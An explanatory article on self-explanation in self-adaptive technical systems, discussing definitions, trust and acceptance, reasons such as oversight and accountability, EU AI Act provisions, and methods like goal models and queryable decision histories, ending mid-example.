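# Self-explanation in autonomous adaptive systems: when a system should explain its behaviour and whether explanation affects acceptance

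## What does it mean for an adaptive system to explain itself?

A self-adaptive system is a technical system that changes its own behaviour or configuration while it runs, in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. Some drones, server clusters, data-centre cooling plants and home heating systems work this way. Because the system selects these changes, called adaptations, at run time, it can do things that neither its users nor its developers expected, and someone may want to know why. In self-explanation, the system itself explains its behaviour to a particular recipient at run time.

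Many researchers hope that self-explanation will do more than inform its recipient. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* and report that the field regards self-explanation as a key factor in trust and, through trust, in the social acceptance of complex systems. This is a claim about people, and testing it requires careful definitions because "explanation", "trust" and "acceptance" each have several meanings in this literature.

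### How a self-adaptive system works

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the useful work, and a managing system, which monitors and changes it. Both operate in an environment that neither can control. In a heated house, the managed system is the boiler with its pump and valves, the managing system is the controller software, and the environment includes the weather and the people who open windows. The managing system runs a loop of four steps, which *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) lists as monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The loop is called MAPE after these steps, or MAPE-K to include the store of knowledge they share.

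The owner of a heating controller wants the rooms at 20 degrees by seven in the morning, and the controller normally fires the boiler at six. One night, in the monitor step, it records that the temperature outside is minus eight and that the rooms are losing heat faster than usual. In the analyse step it calculates, from a stored model of how quickly the house warms up, that a six o'clock start would bring the rooms only to 17 degrees by seven. That would miss the goal, so it compares firing the boiler earlier with starting at six but using hotter water in the radiators. In the plan step it selects the earlier start, which uses less gas, and turns that choice into a sequence of timed commands. In the execute step it sends the commands, and the loop begins again. The noise of the boiler wakes the owner at half past four. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature by a fixed rule, whereas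 this controller has changed its own schedule.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives an example of the same loop in a drone. The analyse step detects that the drone is running low on energy, and the plan step produces a plan to abandon the mission and land safely.

In the heating example, an engineer could read the reason for the early start directly from the stored model, but often nobody can do this. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward which action to take in which state, is now one of the most widely used machine-learning techniques for adaptation, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026). When a neural network holds what the software has learned, even the people who trained it find the link from state to action very hard to read.

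The idea of computers that manage themselves took its present form in 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a March keynote. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was outgrowing people's ability to install, tune and maintain it. Horn took the term from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) wrote that such a system should configure, optimise, heal and protect itself, but they did not list explaining itself among these functions. They expected people eventually to take self-managing systems for granted and to have about as much interest in the details as in how a phone call is routed. Still, one of their examples comes close to self-explanation. An accounting system detects a faulty upgrade,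 goes back to the old version, infers which new module caused the fault and sends a developer a ticket with the diagnosis.

Organic Computing, a German research initiative that took its name from a 2002 workshop and ran as a national priority programme from 2005 to 2011, did add explanation to the list. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, include "self-explaining" among the initiative's "self-x" properties. (Tomforde also co-wrote the 2026 review.) They justify it by the need for human control, without reference to acceptance. The user must keep the final say over a system whose detailed decisions she no longer makes, so the system has to be able to account for those decisions when she asks.

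### What counts as an explanation

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and combines parts of them into a common one. Its running example is a coffee machine in a smart home. Bob orders a coffee at the machine several times, gets nothing and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The failed order is the explanandum, or the thing to be explained. The app is the explainer, and Bob is the recipient, or explainee. The definition also includes a context, made up of the people, devices, conditions and time involved, and a goal, such as Bob being satisfied with the machine or trusting it. The process starts with an explanation need, which means that Bob does not understand something. A maintenance worker would have a different need when looking at the same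 failed order, so the definition refers to target groups rather than users in general.

Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to what a typical member of some target group understands about the explanandum, given a particular context and goal. One of the older definitions required an explanation to make the recipient understand. Leue and colleagues prefer "contributes" because, in their view, people seldom get what they need from a single message, and explaining usually takes some back and forth.

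A system is then explainable if it has some means of producing such explanations, and the system that explains need not be the one that acted. If the same system does both (S<sub>E</sub> = S<sub>X</sub>, in their notation), it is self-explainable. Read strictly, this means that Bob's coffee machine has not explained itself if the app is a separate system, but if both are parts of one smart home, the home has explained itself. Beyer and colleagues are less strict and allow a separate explaining component to count as a module of the extended system, provided that the explanation comes about autonomously. That seems sensible, since otherwise the answer would depend on where an engineer happened to draw the system boundaries.

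Leue and colleagues end by tightening their definition of explanation to require that the information be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding. This excludes false accounts. The restriction is understandable, since people don't want machines to give false accounts of themselves, but it makes some questions hard to ask. For example, an experimenter testing whether people trust a system more after a plausible falsehood needs a word for what those people received. It is simpler to use "explanation" more broadly, including for false accounts, and to call an explanation faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the behaviour.

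An explanation can also be faithful to a system's reasoning but wrong about the world. Suppose the heating controller gives the explanation "The boiler started early because a six o'clock start would have left the rooms at 17 degrees", but its model of the house is wrong and six o'clock would have been early enough. The explanation is mistaken about the house, but it still correctly states why the controller acted if "would have" is read as the controller's own estimate. Leue and colleagues allow for part of this problem when they note that engineers can achieve provably correct models of a system but not fully correct models of its context.

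The literature separates explaining a model in general (a "global" explanation) from explaining one piece of its behaviour (a "local" explanation). Gajcin and colleagues give an example of each from a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, in which a learned controller moves bicycles to where riders will need them. Their global explanation is a diagram of 100 simulated runs, which shows that the controller mostly sends bicycles from the stations where they pile up to the stations that run short. Their local explanation shows why the controller chose one particular transfer, given the bicycle stocks and the weather at that moment, by presenting a similar situation in which it would have chosen differently.

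Beyer and colleagues treat self-explanation as local. For them, a global explanation covers a model's capabilities and limitations, while a local one must include all three of the following: the important features that led to the behaviour (grounds), at least one reason for it (cause), and the steps it consisted of (effects). They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime". The heating controller would meet this standard with a message such as: "The boiler started at 4.30 instead of 6.00. It is minus eight outside and the rooms are cooling quickly, so the usual start would have missed 20 degrees by seven." Beyer and colleagues also allow explanations shortly after the event, and forensic ones that follow a longer analysis of a complicated failure.

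This definition excludes many methods that are called explanations elsewhere. Two popular techniques for explaining machine-learning models, LIME and SHAP, score the inputs by how much each contributed to an output. LIME makes small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the way the output responds, while SHAP divides the credit among the inputs with a formula from cooperative game theory. Applied to the heating controller, either might return something like "outdoor temperature 0.6, cooling rate 0.3, hour of day 0.1". The owner would learn which inputs affected the decision, but not why cold weather made an earlier start necessary or what the alternative was. In their review, Beyer and colleagues therefore excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP. They treat heatmaps over medical images the same way, because the highlighted pixels may help a doctor, but the doctor still has to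 work out how they relate to the diagnosis.

Is that too strict? An engineer who knows the heating software well could look at the three numbers and fill in the rest. Under Leue and colleagues' first definition, which turns on the recipient, the ranking would count as an explanation for her, though not for the owner. Beyer and colleagues fix the required content in advance, and so it counts for neither. For household users and passengers the two definitions will mostly agree. The choice matters more for judging the state of the field, since under the stricter definition only 24 of the 105 reviewed studies deal with self-explainability, and the reviewers say that they applied even this standard with some flexibility, because many of the 24 describe concepts or early prototypes. (They also propose a scale of levels of self-explainability, on which present systems stand low.)

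The exclusion of LIME and SHAP also shows how self-explanation differs from explainable AI, the much larger field those techniques belong to. Explainable AI tries to give insight into the inner workings of AI models. Self-explanation explains what a system did, and it covers technical systems of any kind, including ones with no learned component. The owner of the house may not need to know anything about the internals. Where a learned model drives the adaptation, a technique from explainable AI can supply part of the explanation, and Beyer and colleagues expect self-explaining systems to use such techniques.

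They also distinguish self-explanation from some related ideas. An interpretable system exposes its workings and leaves the user to make sense of them. A self-aware system, in the engineering sense, gathers information about itself for its own use. A self-diagnosing system finds faults but may not report them in terms anyone can follow. By these distinctions, a complete log of what the heating controller measured and did is not an explanation, because nobody has selected or phrased any of it for a reader.

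### Understanding, trust, reliance and acceptance

Under Leue and colleagues' definition, information that adds nothing to understanding is not an explanation. The definition includes trust only as one possible goal, which an explanation can fail to achieve. The claim that a recipient who now understands the system will also trust and use it therefore needs separate evidence.

Leue and colleagues adopt an account of understanding as a set of abilities, ranging from recognising what a piece of information is about to assessing it or designing with it. A fair test would ask a boiler's owner to predict what it will do on the next freezing night, rather than ask whether she feels informed.

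*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. Beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and people act on their intentions only as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may also think poorly of a system and have to rely on it anyway.

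More reliance is not always better, either. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Raees and Papangelis accordingly use "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, and they argue that trust scores do not show whether people do this.

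*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) therefore argues that trust and reliance should be measured differently. Questionnaires and interviews can capture trust, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do, such as how far they move their own estimate towards a machine's advice. Someone who first guesses a price of 100, sees the machine suggest 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

Acceptance is willingness to use a system, or continued use of it. It is related to reliance but not the same. An owner who keeps a heating controller for years but overrides it every cold morning has accepted it, in one sense, without relying on it much.

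A driverless ferry shows how understanding, trust, acceptance and reliance can differ. Suppose a passenger on the quay sees the ferry stop in mid-canal and reads on a screen that a kayak is crossing and the ferry will wait until the way is clear. She fully understands the manoeuvre and could say what the ferry would do if a second kayak appeared. She may even trust it to steer. But she walks round by the bridge instead, because there is no crew and she wonders who would help her in an evacuation. Another passenger has never looked at the screen but crosses every day because the bridge is a long way off. If the ferry did carry a safety operator, his reliance on it would show in whether he let it steer or took the controls.

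The *milliAmpere2*, an 8.6-metre autonomous ferry belonging to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, carried the public across a 100-metre canal in Trondheim in 2022 and again in 2024. *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* (Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, 2026) analyses 164 interviews with people who had just made the crossing in the 2022 trial. One theme was whether passengers could understand the ferry's manoeuvres without a visible operator. Others included the boat's motion, docking, the timing of the on-demand service, and access between vessel and quay. Explaining the ferry's decisions would do little to help a wheelchair user cross a gap at the quay.

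The survey from the 2024 trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. Veitch, Sitompul and Alsos (2025), in *Dataset on passenger experience after riding an autonomous ferry*, collected answers from 146 of roughly 2,300 passengers and asked separately about willingness to ride without a safety host. This question was needed because safety operators were on board for every crossing, so boarding did not show whether a passenger would ride without one. The invitation to take part was on a poster aboard the ferry, so people who understood the ferry but chose not to board never saw it.

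## Why should an adaptive system explain itself at all?

Researchers give several independent reasons why adaptive systems should explain themselves. Some concern puzzled users, while others concern developers looking for a fault, supervisors with a veto, or strangers the system has harmed. Only the argument from acceptance depends on whether explanations make people more willing to use a system.

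### Surprise

Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues made an early case for self-explanation in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (2012), and knew of no previous discussion of the idea for this class of system. They argue that developers cannot foresee all the conditions an adaptive system will meet, so developers build in assumptions. When an assumption fails, the system may change its behaviour, which can surprise both customers and developers. They also argue that people cannot judge surprising behaviour just by watching it, and need to know what the system was trying to achieve and what made it change.

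Their example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner in a flat. Its designers want it to be cheap to run and not to trip anyone. Cleaning at night uses cheaper electricity, but someone who gets up in the dark may fall over the machine. Cleaning when the flat is empty removes that danger but costs more if the flat is empty only by day. Since neither option meets both goals, the designers assume that the machine is unlikely to trip anyone and choose night cleaning.

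They cannot check this assumption in advance because it depends on the habits of people they have never met, so they have the machine check it during operation. The assumption stands as long as the light level stays constant and the motion sensor registers no knock. If a light comes on or something hits the machine, it switches to cleaning when the flat is empty.

After a while the owners find that the machine costs more to run than they expected. With self-explanation, they could learn that it has to avoid tripping people and has been unable to clean at night because they keep waking up and turning on the lights. They now understand the behaviour but still find the cost unacceptable, so they ask the developers to change the software so that it gives up on night cleaning only after two interrupted nights in a row. The developers find in the machine's history that the lights come on more often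 than anyone had expected, and that the owners really do walk about at night. They decide to let the machine clean late, so after an interruption it tries again the following night before it falls back on cleaning when the flat is empty.

The machine in this story has no fault. It did what its designers specified, in circumstances they had expected to be rare, and this behaviour puzzled its owners. The explanation lets the owners make a precise complaint, which leads to a better design, but it does not reconcile them to the existing machine. The story is therefore a good argument for explanation as a way to get a system changed, rather than as a way to get people to accept it as it is.

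Bencomo and colleagues also believe that *only* self-explanation can give users confidence and let developers understand what they observe. This seems too strong. The owners could not have worked out the same facts from ordinary logs, but Bencomo and colleagues concede that developers could have, given time.

### Diagnosis

Unusual behaviour in a conventional program often indicates a bug, but in an adaptive system it may be what the designers intended, so developers need a way to tell faults from sound adaptations.

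*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar where participants discussed a car navigation system meant to find the fastest way home. The system directs the driver off the motorway, along a slower road, and back on at the next junction. It has received a report of an accident on the stretch it avoids, but the detour looks like a mistake. A map error could have produced the same detour, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the route alone. Greenyer and colleagues want engineers to be able to find out why a failure occurred and how to reproduce it. Failures are hard to reproduce when a system's behaviour depends on what has happened to it since it left the factory.

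A defective light sensor could have caused a similar problem in the vacuum cleaner, making it switch to daytime cleaning and run up the same bill. If its explanation had mentioned the lights, the owners could have replied that they had slept through every night, which would have pointed the developers to the sensor.

However, developers can read technical records, so diagnosis is mainly a reason to keep a good history of adaptations. It is a weaker reason for the system to turn that history into an explanation, except where users or support staff are the first to look into a problem.

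### Oversight

Organic Computing researchers wanted systems to explain themselves to help people control them. The argument assumes that a person has the authority to stop or reverse an adaptation, and that she will use this authority badly if she does not know why the system adapted.

An explanation can help an operator judge an adaptive system's decision by showing her a premise that she can check against information the system lacks. Suppose the software running a server cluster proposes to switch off a third of the machines in the middle of the afternoon, and the operator can veto the proposal. If she sees only the proposal, she can approve it out of habit or block it out of caution. If she also sees that the software predicts low demand because one monitoring station has reported no traffic since noon, she may remember that a technician unplugged that station at lunch.

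Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, takes human control over decisions to be the real purpose behind demands for explainable AI, although he criticises those demands. An explanation lets a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision for which she might otherwise have formal responsibility but little control. Robbins also notes that the driver of an automated car may not be able to grasp the situation in time to act. The argument from oversight is therefore much stronger for slow decisions, such as the one about the servers, than for emergency braking, which is over before the driver can read an explanation.

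### Accountability

The people a system affects are often not the people who operate it. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The answer is that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible. She asks further about the alternatives and learns that the image-processing software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human, because the packages he was carrying partly hid him. The car had therefore prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it.

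The first answer may have been faithful, but an investigator who stopped there would have missed the most important cause. Accountability therefore requires explanations that people can question further. It also requires a tamper-proof record, since the manufacturer may have a strong interest in what it contains. Winikoff lists this as a problem engineers still have to solve.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, makes the corresponding argument for credit, insurance and housing. It argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they do not know how it was made. Robbins is less sure that an explanation enables them to do this. A rejected loan applicant may learn that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her and still not know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. He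 thinks the explanation should go to the loan officer for the purpose of control, because the officer can judge. He allows that the applicant may need one for other purposes, such as contesting an error or finding out what she could change.

### Acceptance

Bencomo and colleagues write that users may stop using a self-adaptive system if they cannot understand it. This is an argument for self-explanation only if explanations would give users that understanding and users who understood the system would keep using it. The vacuum cleaner's owners understood it and were still dissatisfied, which shows that understanding does not guarantee continued use.

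### Is proven reliability enough?

Some medical ethicists object that careful testing deserves more confidence than a good explanation, and that preferring an intelligible system to a more accurate one can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should use a diagnostic program only for the specific tasks at which it outperforms the alternatives.

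For adaptive machines, the objection is that passengers on a driverless ferry need a good safety record more than they need reasons on a screen. This seems right, if incomplete, because passengers would choose a ferry that had no collisions over one that explained its collisions.

However, testing shows how a system will behave only under conditions like those of the test, and adaptive systems exist to cope with conditions that change. Bencomo and colleagues describe GridStix, a network of flood sensors on the River Ribble in England. The developers had used laboratory measurements to guide their choice of radio technology and routing, but on the river, the banks, trees and rain affected the signals considerably. They then enabled the network to check its original assumptions and switch to a configuration that nobody had prescribed for those circumstances. Once a system can do this, tests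 cover less of its possible behaviour, so an operator would have reason to ask why it had left the tested configuration, even if its record so far was excellent.

Reliability also depends on the specification it is measured against. The vacuum cleaner met its specification every night, so testing it against that specification would have found no fault. The problem was in the specification itself, and the owners needed an explanation to see what they wanted changed.

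In medicine, critics reply that patients benefit from a program only through how doctors interpret its output, so a slightly less accurate program that doctors can understand may do more good. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The distinction matters for self-adaptive systems because they usually act on their own conclusions.

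### Does the need belong to the machine or to the decision?

Robbins argues that decisions that can cause harm require explanations, whoever or whatever makes them, and that people who call for explainable AI wrongly attach the requirement to the system instead of the decision. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but does not mind if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. He thinks requiring AI to be explicable in general is as absurd as requiring it of children. In his view, software that flags a suspicious card payment does not need to give reasons, because the customer confirms or denies the payment.

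This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but much of the case for self-explanation still stands. Robbins discusses when it would be wrong to act without an explanation, and he accepts that explanations can be useful in other cases. The arguments from surprise and diagnosis require only that explanations be useful. For example, the owners of a vacuum cleaner that runs during the day would like to know why, even though it has done nothing wrong.

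Sorting decisions by their stakes is also difficult in practice, because the designer has to settle what the system will record and be able to explain before it has made any decisions. Switching off a radio link to save power, for example, may be trivial in a dry month but dangerous during a flood. It may therefore make sense to build a system that can explain a wide range of adaptations but does so sparingly.

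Robbins also argues that people can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he says, they could write the considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This conclusion is too hasty. A judge can recognise that skin colour is a bad reason for classifying someone as dangerous without being able to list all the good reasons, let alone weigh them. Similarly, the server operator can spot a dead monitoring station without knowing how to forecast demand.

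Rule-based software can also need to explain itself. Robbins regards such software as explicable already, because the code contains its reasons. But the vacuum cleaner runs on rules of this kind, and its owners were baffled because they had no way to use the code to explain their electricity bill.

### What explanation costs

A self-explaining system is more work to build. According to Bencomo and colleagues, it has to monitor its own behaviour and reason about it, keep a history of its adaptations, and maintain a link between its requirements and its running components, both of which may change. It must then express the result in terms its recipients understand. They describe these tasks without measuring the effort, and they admit that some users may still find an explanation too complex. Winikoff notes that a complete trace of a system's execution could also take a lot of storage, although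 some recording methods keep only the key information and still let engineers reconstruct earlier states.

Explanations also take the recipient's time and attention. An operator who is reading about the last adaptation is not watching for the next problem, and if she received a message about every routine change, she would soon learn to ignore them all.

These drawbacks are a stronger argument against constant explanation than against any explanation at all. If the system doesn't explain itself, someone still has to answer the owner who calls about the bill. Bencomo and colleagues hope that support staff could handle such calls using the system's own explanations, without asking a developer to study the logs. Whether the savings would cover the cost of development probably depends on how often the system surprises people. A single explanation is worth giving if it would improve the recipient's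 decision enough to justify the delay, and researchers have modelled this trade-off for an operator with a veto.

### What law and standards require

European law reflects the arguments from oversight and accountability, but it applies much more readily to a decision to refuse a loan than to the actions of a moving machine. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions and to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Neither article requires a system to explain a particular action at run time, and good instructions with a clear display might be enough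 to comply. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide these explanations, so even Article 86 does not require the system to explain itself.

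In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the postponement does not extend to it. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when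 the high-risk rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. On a plain reading, someone whose bank refuses her a loan in late 2026 may have a right under Article 86 that the bank does not yet have to honour. She may do better under EU data protection law, which has its own rules on fully automated decisions.

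Article 86 of the EU AI Act would not help a passenger who wonders why a driverless ferry has stopped for a kayak. No deployer has made a decision about her, and a short delay has no legal or comparable effect. The article also excludes the part of Annex III closest to adaptive machinery. According to agentliability.eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the excluded systems are safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

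Articles 13 and 14 only partly cover physical machines. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own safety legislation, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but it also required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A high-risk factory robot should therefore be subject to some version of the transparency and oversight duties. The heating controller probably will not be, because under the amended Act, software that serves only convenience, automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

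The closest thing to a rule about manoeuvres is IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users, the general public and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a person can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. Manufacturers can choose a lower level or ignore the standard unless a contract or another law makes it binding.

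## How does a system work out and state its own reasons?

A system can easily report its last action by reading it from its log. Giving the reason is harder, because the software has to connect the action with the goal it served, the alternatives available, and the measurement that determined the choice. Self-adaptive systems have an advantage because they already need much of this information to choose their adaptations.

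### Assumptions that the system can check

GridStix, the network of flood sensors on the River Ribble, shows how a system can reuse the information behind an adaptation to explain it. Its 14 nodes measured the river's depth and flow, shared the work of predicting floods, and sent their results to a gateway node with a mobile-phone link to Lancaster University. They ran on batteries and solar panels and could communicate by WiFi or Bluetooth. In laboratory tests, WiFi's longer range gave the nodes more routes to the gateway, so the network was less likely to break up when one failed, but WiFi also used more power.

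The better choice depended on the river's condition. For calm water, which the designers expected most of the time, they prioritized saving power. For high water or a flood, when losing nodes could spoil the predictions, they prioritized a robust network and specified WiFi.

Bencomo and colleagues record this choice in a goal model, a diagram that the software can also read while it runs. One goal is to transmit data, which the system can do by WiFi or Bluetooth. Links show whether each radio helps or hurts two qualities the designers want, low power consumption and resilience. Each radio helps one and hurts the other, so the designers decide between them by writing a "claim", or assumption, into the model. For floods, the claim is that Bluetooth is too risky.

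No sensor can measure "too risky", so the designers break the claim down into smaller ones until they reach statements that the network can check. The claim stands as long as both of these conditions hold:

- The river is above a safe depth, or is rising fast enough to pass it soon.
- Bluetooth has broken up the network more than WiFi has, or there is too little data to tell.

In logical notation, leaving out the intermediate steps:

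Bluetooth too risky ⇔ (deep ∨ rising) ∧ (worse than WiFi ∨ ¬enough data)

Under the clause about too little data, the designers' assumption stays in force until the network has collected measurements for some minimum period. After that, it is dropped only if the measurements show that Bluetooth has performed no worse.

In Bencomo and colleagues' example, the second condition becomes false, which makes the claim false because it needs both conditions. The software then evaluates the goal model again without the claim. Bluetooth now ranks higher than WiFi on power and resilience combined, so the software replaces the WiFi component with the Bluetooth one, although the river is in flood and the designers had specified WiFi for floods.

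Explaining the switch means following the same steps backwards. An operator notices that the batteries are lasting longer than expected. The record of adaptations shows that the network has been using Bluetooth in high water, and the record of measurements shows which claim failed just before the switch. The explanation might be: "The sensors are using Bluetooth during the flood. The designers chose WiFi because they expected Bluetooth to cut more sensors off. It has not done so, and it uses less power." Bencomo and colleagues worked out the explanation from the trace themselves rather than building a component to write it.

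This method's main attraction is that the same model drives the adaptation and supplies the reason, which makes it easier to keep the explanation faithful. The trace also helps developers diagnose faults. If a software fault had caused the switch, the trace would show a change of radio with no failed claim before it, and a developer would know to look for a bug.

By then the Ribble network was out of service, so Bencomo and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator based on several months of its data. They ran the original network and the version with claims through the same sequence of river conditions, with random node failures, and varied the cloud cover over the solar panels. Above about 40% cloud, checking the claims brought no benefit. At 30%, the original network stopped giving useful results after about 180 hours, while the version with claims lasted about 250 (averages of three runs).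 These figures measure the benefit of the adaptation and would have been the same if the network could not explain anything. The experiment did not show an explanation to any user.

The method also requires designers to doubt an assumption in advance, write it down, find a way to monitor it, and provide the alternative that the system switches to if it fails. Bencomo and colleagues restrict the method to what they call foreseeable change, where designers know which facts they are missing. If an assumption that nobody thought to question turns out to be false, no recorded claim fails, and the model contains no reason for the system to give.

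### Searching the system's history

A goal model can explain a single switch, but some behaviour makes sense only when viewed over a longer period. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez, Bencomo and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an adaptive system should store its whole decision history in a form that people can query.

The system stores its history in a temporal graph database. A graph database stores items and the relationships between them, such as which observation a decision was based on. A temporal one also keeps earlier states of the graph, so a user can go back to any moment, and it saves space by storing only what changed. At each step the system records its measurements, its estimate of how well it is meeting each goal, the available actions, the value it expected from each, and the action it took. A user can then search the record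 with a query language that includes terms such as "always", "never" and "until".

The test case is a simulated network that protects data by copying it between servers. It can use a layout with just enough links to connect all the servers, which saves energy, or one with spare links, which is more reliable. The software uses indirect measurements to estimate the probability that the network is reliable enough, because it cannot observe this directly. It compares the estimate with a target of 0.9 and plans several steps ahead before choosing a layout.

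The software looks ahead, so it may accept a loss now for a gain later, and someone watching the figures fall may conclude that it has made a mistake. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues therefore wrote a query for moments when reliability was below target, fell further after the system's choice, and then rose above its starting point. At step 719, for example, the reliability estimate was 0.852, fell to 0.841, and then rose to 0.935 two steps after the decision. The query found 29 such cases in a run of 2,000 steps, and the system could show these to a worried user.

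This explanation is weaker than it looks because the query picks out only the decisions that turned out well. A user who wants to know whether to worry also needs to know how many turned out badly. A noisy estimate that happens to be low will also tend to rise again whatever the system does, so some of the 29 recoveries may have had nothing to do with foresight. The database also holds the value that the software predicted for each layout at step 719. Comparing those two numbers would give an explanation closer to the actual reason for the choice.

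Keeping and searching the history takes time. The simulation took about 37.5 minutes without the database and 43.5 with it, mainly because each search went through the entire history. When Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set the database beforehand to mark certain kinds of moment, the time fell to 38.4 minutes. However, this speeds up answers only to questions that somebody has anticipated.

The amount of data grows much faster when software learns by trial and error. *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021) used the approach to explain to developers the behaviour of simulated drones that carry mobile-phone base stations and learn where to hover to connect the most people. One training run with two drones produced 40,000 recorded states, and a query over all of them took about 43 seconds. Storing only one step in ten cut this to under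 five seconds with no statistically significant change in the average number of people connected, but storing one step in 500 did change the averages significantly.

Sampling works for averages, but it is a poor basis for explaining particular actions. If the database keeps one step in ten, a developer who asks about a certain move will find no record of it nine times out of ten. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues also tried filtering by event, so that the database keeps the steps someone is likely to ask about. One filter picked out steps where a drone did not take the action it currently rated highest. Learning software does this on purpose, to find out whether another action might be better. These steps made up between 1% and 8% of the total, depending on the algorithm. If a developer asks why a drone flew east at one of them, the faithful answer is that the software was testing an alternative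 to its highest-rated action.

Another query counted how often a phone passed from one drone to the other within three steps, which should seldom happen if the drones cooperate well. The version that learned with a neural network had 82,176 of these handovers, while two simpler versions had 1,784 and 590. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues think this helps developers understand why the neural network performed worst. It may, but handovers can't fully explain performance, because the version with 1,784 connected more people than the one with 590. A query finds events that happened together, and the developer still has to work out which caused which.

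In *History-Aware Explanations* (2022), the same group, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, used the history to let a person correct the system. They returned to the network of servers and added charts of how well it was meeting its targets for cost, reliability and performance. From step 324 of a simulated run, the network kept losing data while using the cheaper layout. Its reliability stayed mostly below target, but the software did not change the layout because its initial priorities favoured the cheaper one. The user saw all this in the charts and raised the priority of reliability at step 646. Before the change took effect, the system displayed a text about how much difference it would make. Reliability then rose, and cost and performance became slightly worse but stayed within their targets.

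This user could correct the priorities herself, whereas the owners of the imaginary vacuum cleaner had to send a request to its developers. But she was not a typical user, because members of the system's development team carried out the evaluation and assumed an operator who was experienced, attentive, confident and under little stress. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether other people would accept the system.

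Since a record alone is not an explanation, Beyer and colleagues do not count these methods as self-explanation, but they say the methods would need relatively little extra work to qualify. That seems right, since the database may contain everything an explanation needs, but a user has to know what to ask and often has to interpret a table or chart.

### A loop for building explanations

In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019) divide explaining into four phases: monitor, analyse, build and explain. They model this framework, MAB-EX, on the MAPE loop, but it ends by giving a recipient an explanation rather than by changing the system. Engineers can also add it to a system that does not adapt.

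In their example, a driver approaches roadworks on the opposite side of the road. Her lane looks free, but a display in the car shows an instruction to stop. Approaching cars register by radio with a controller, which decides which cars may enter the narrow section. The driver cannot see that a car is already coming through from the other end, or that an emergency vehicle behind it has also registered.

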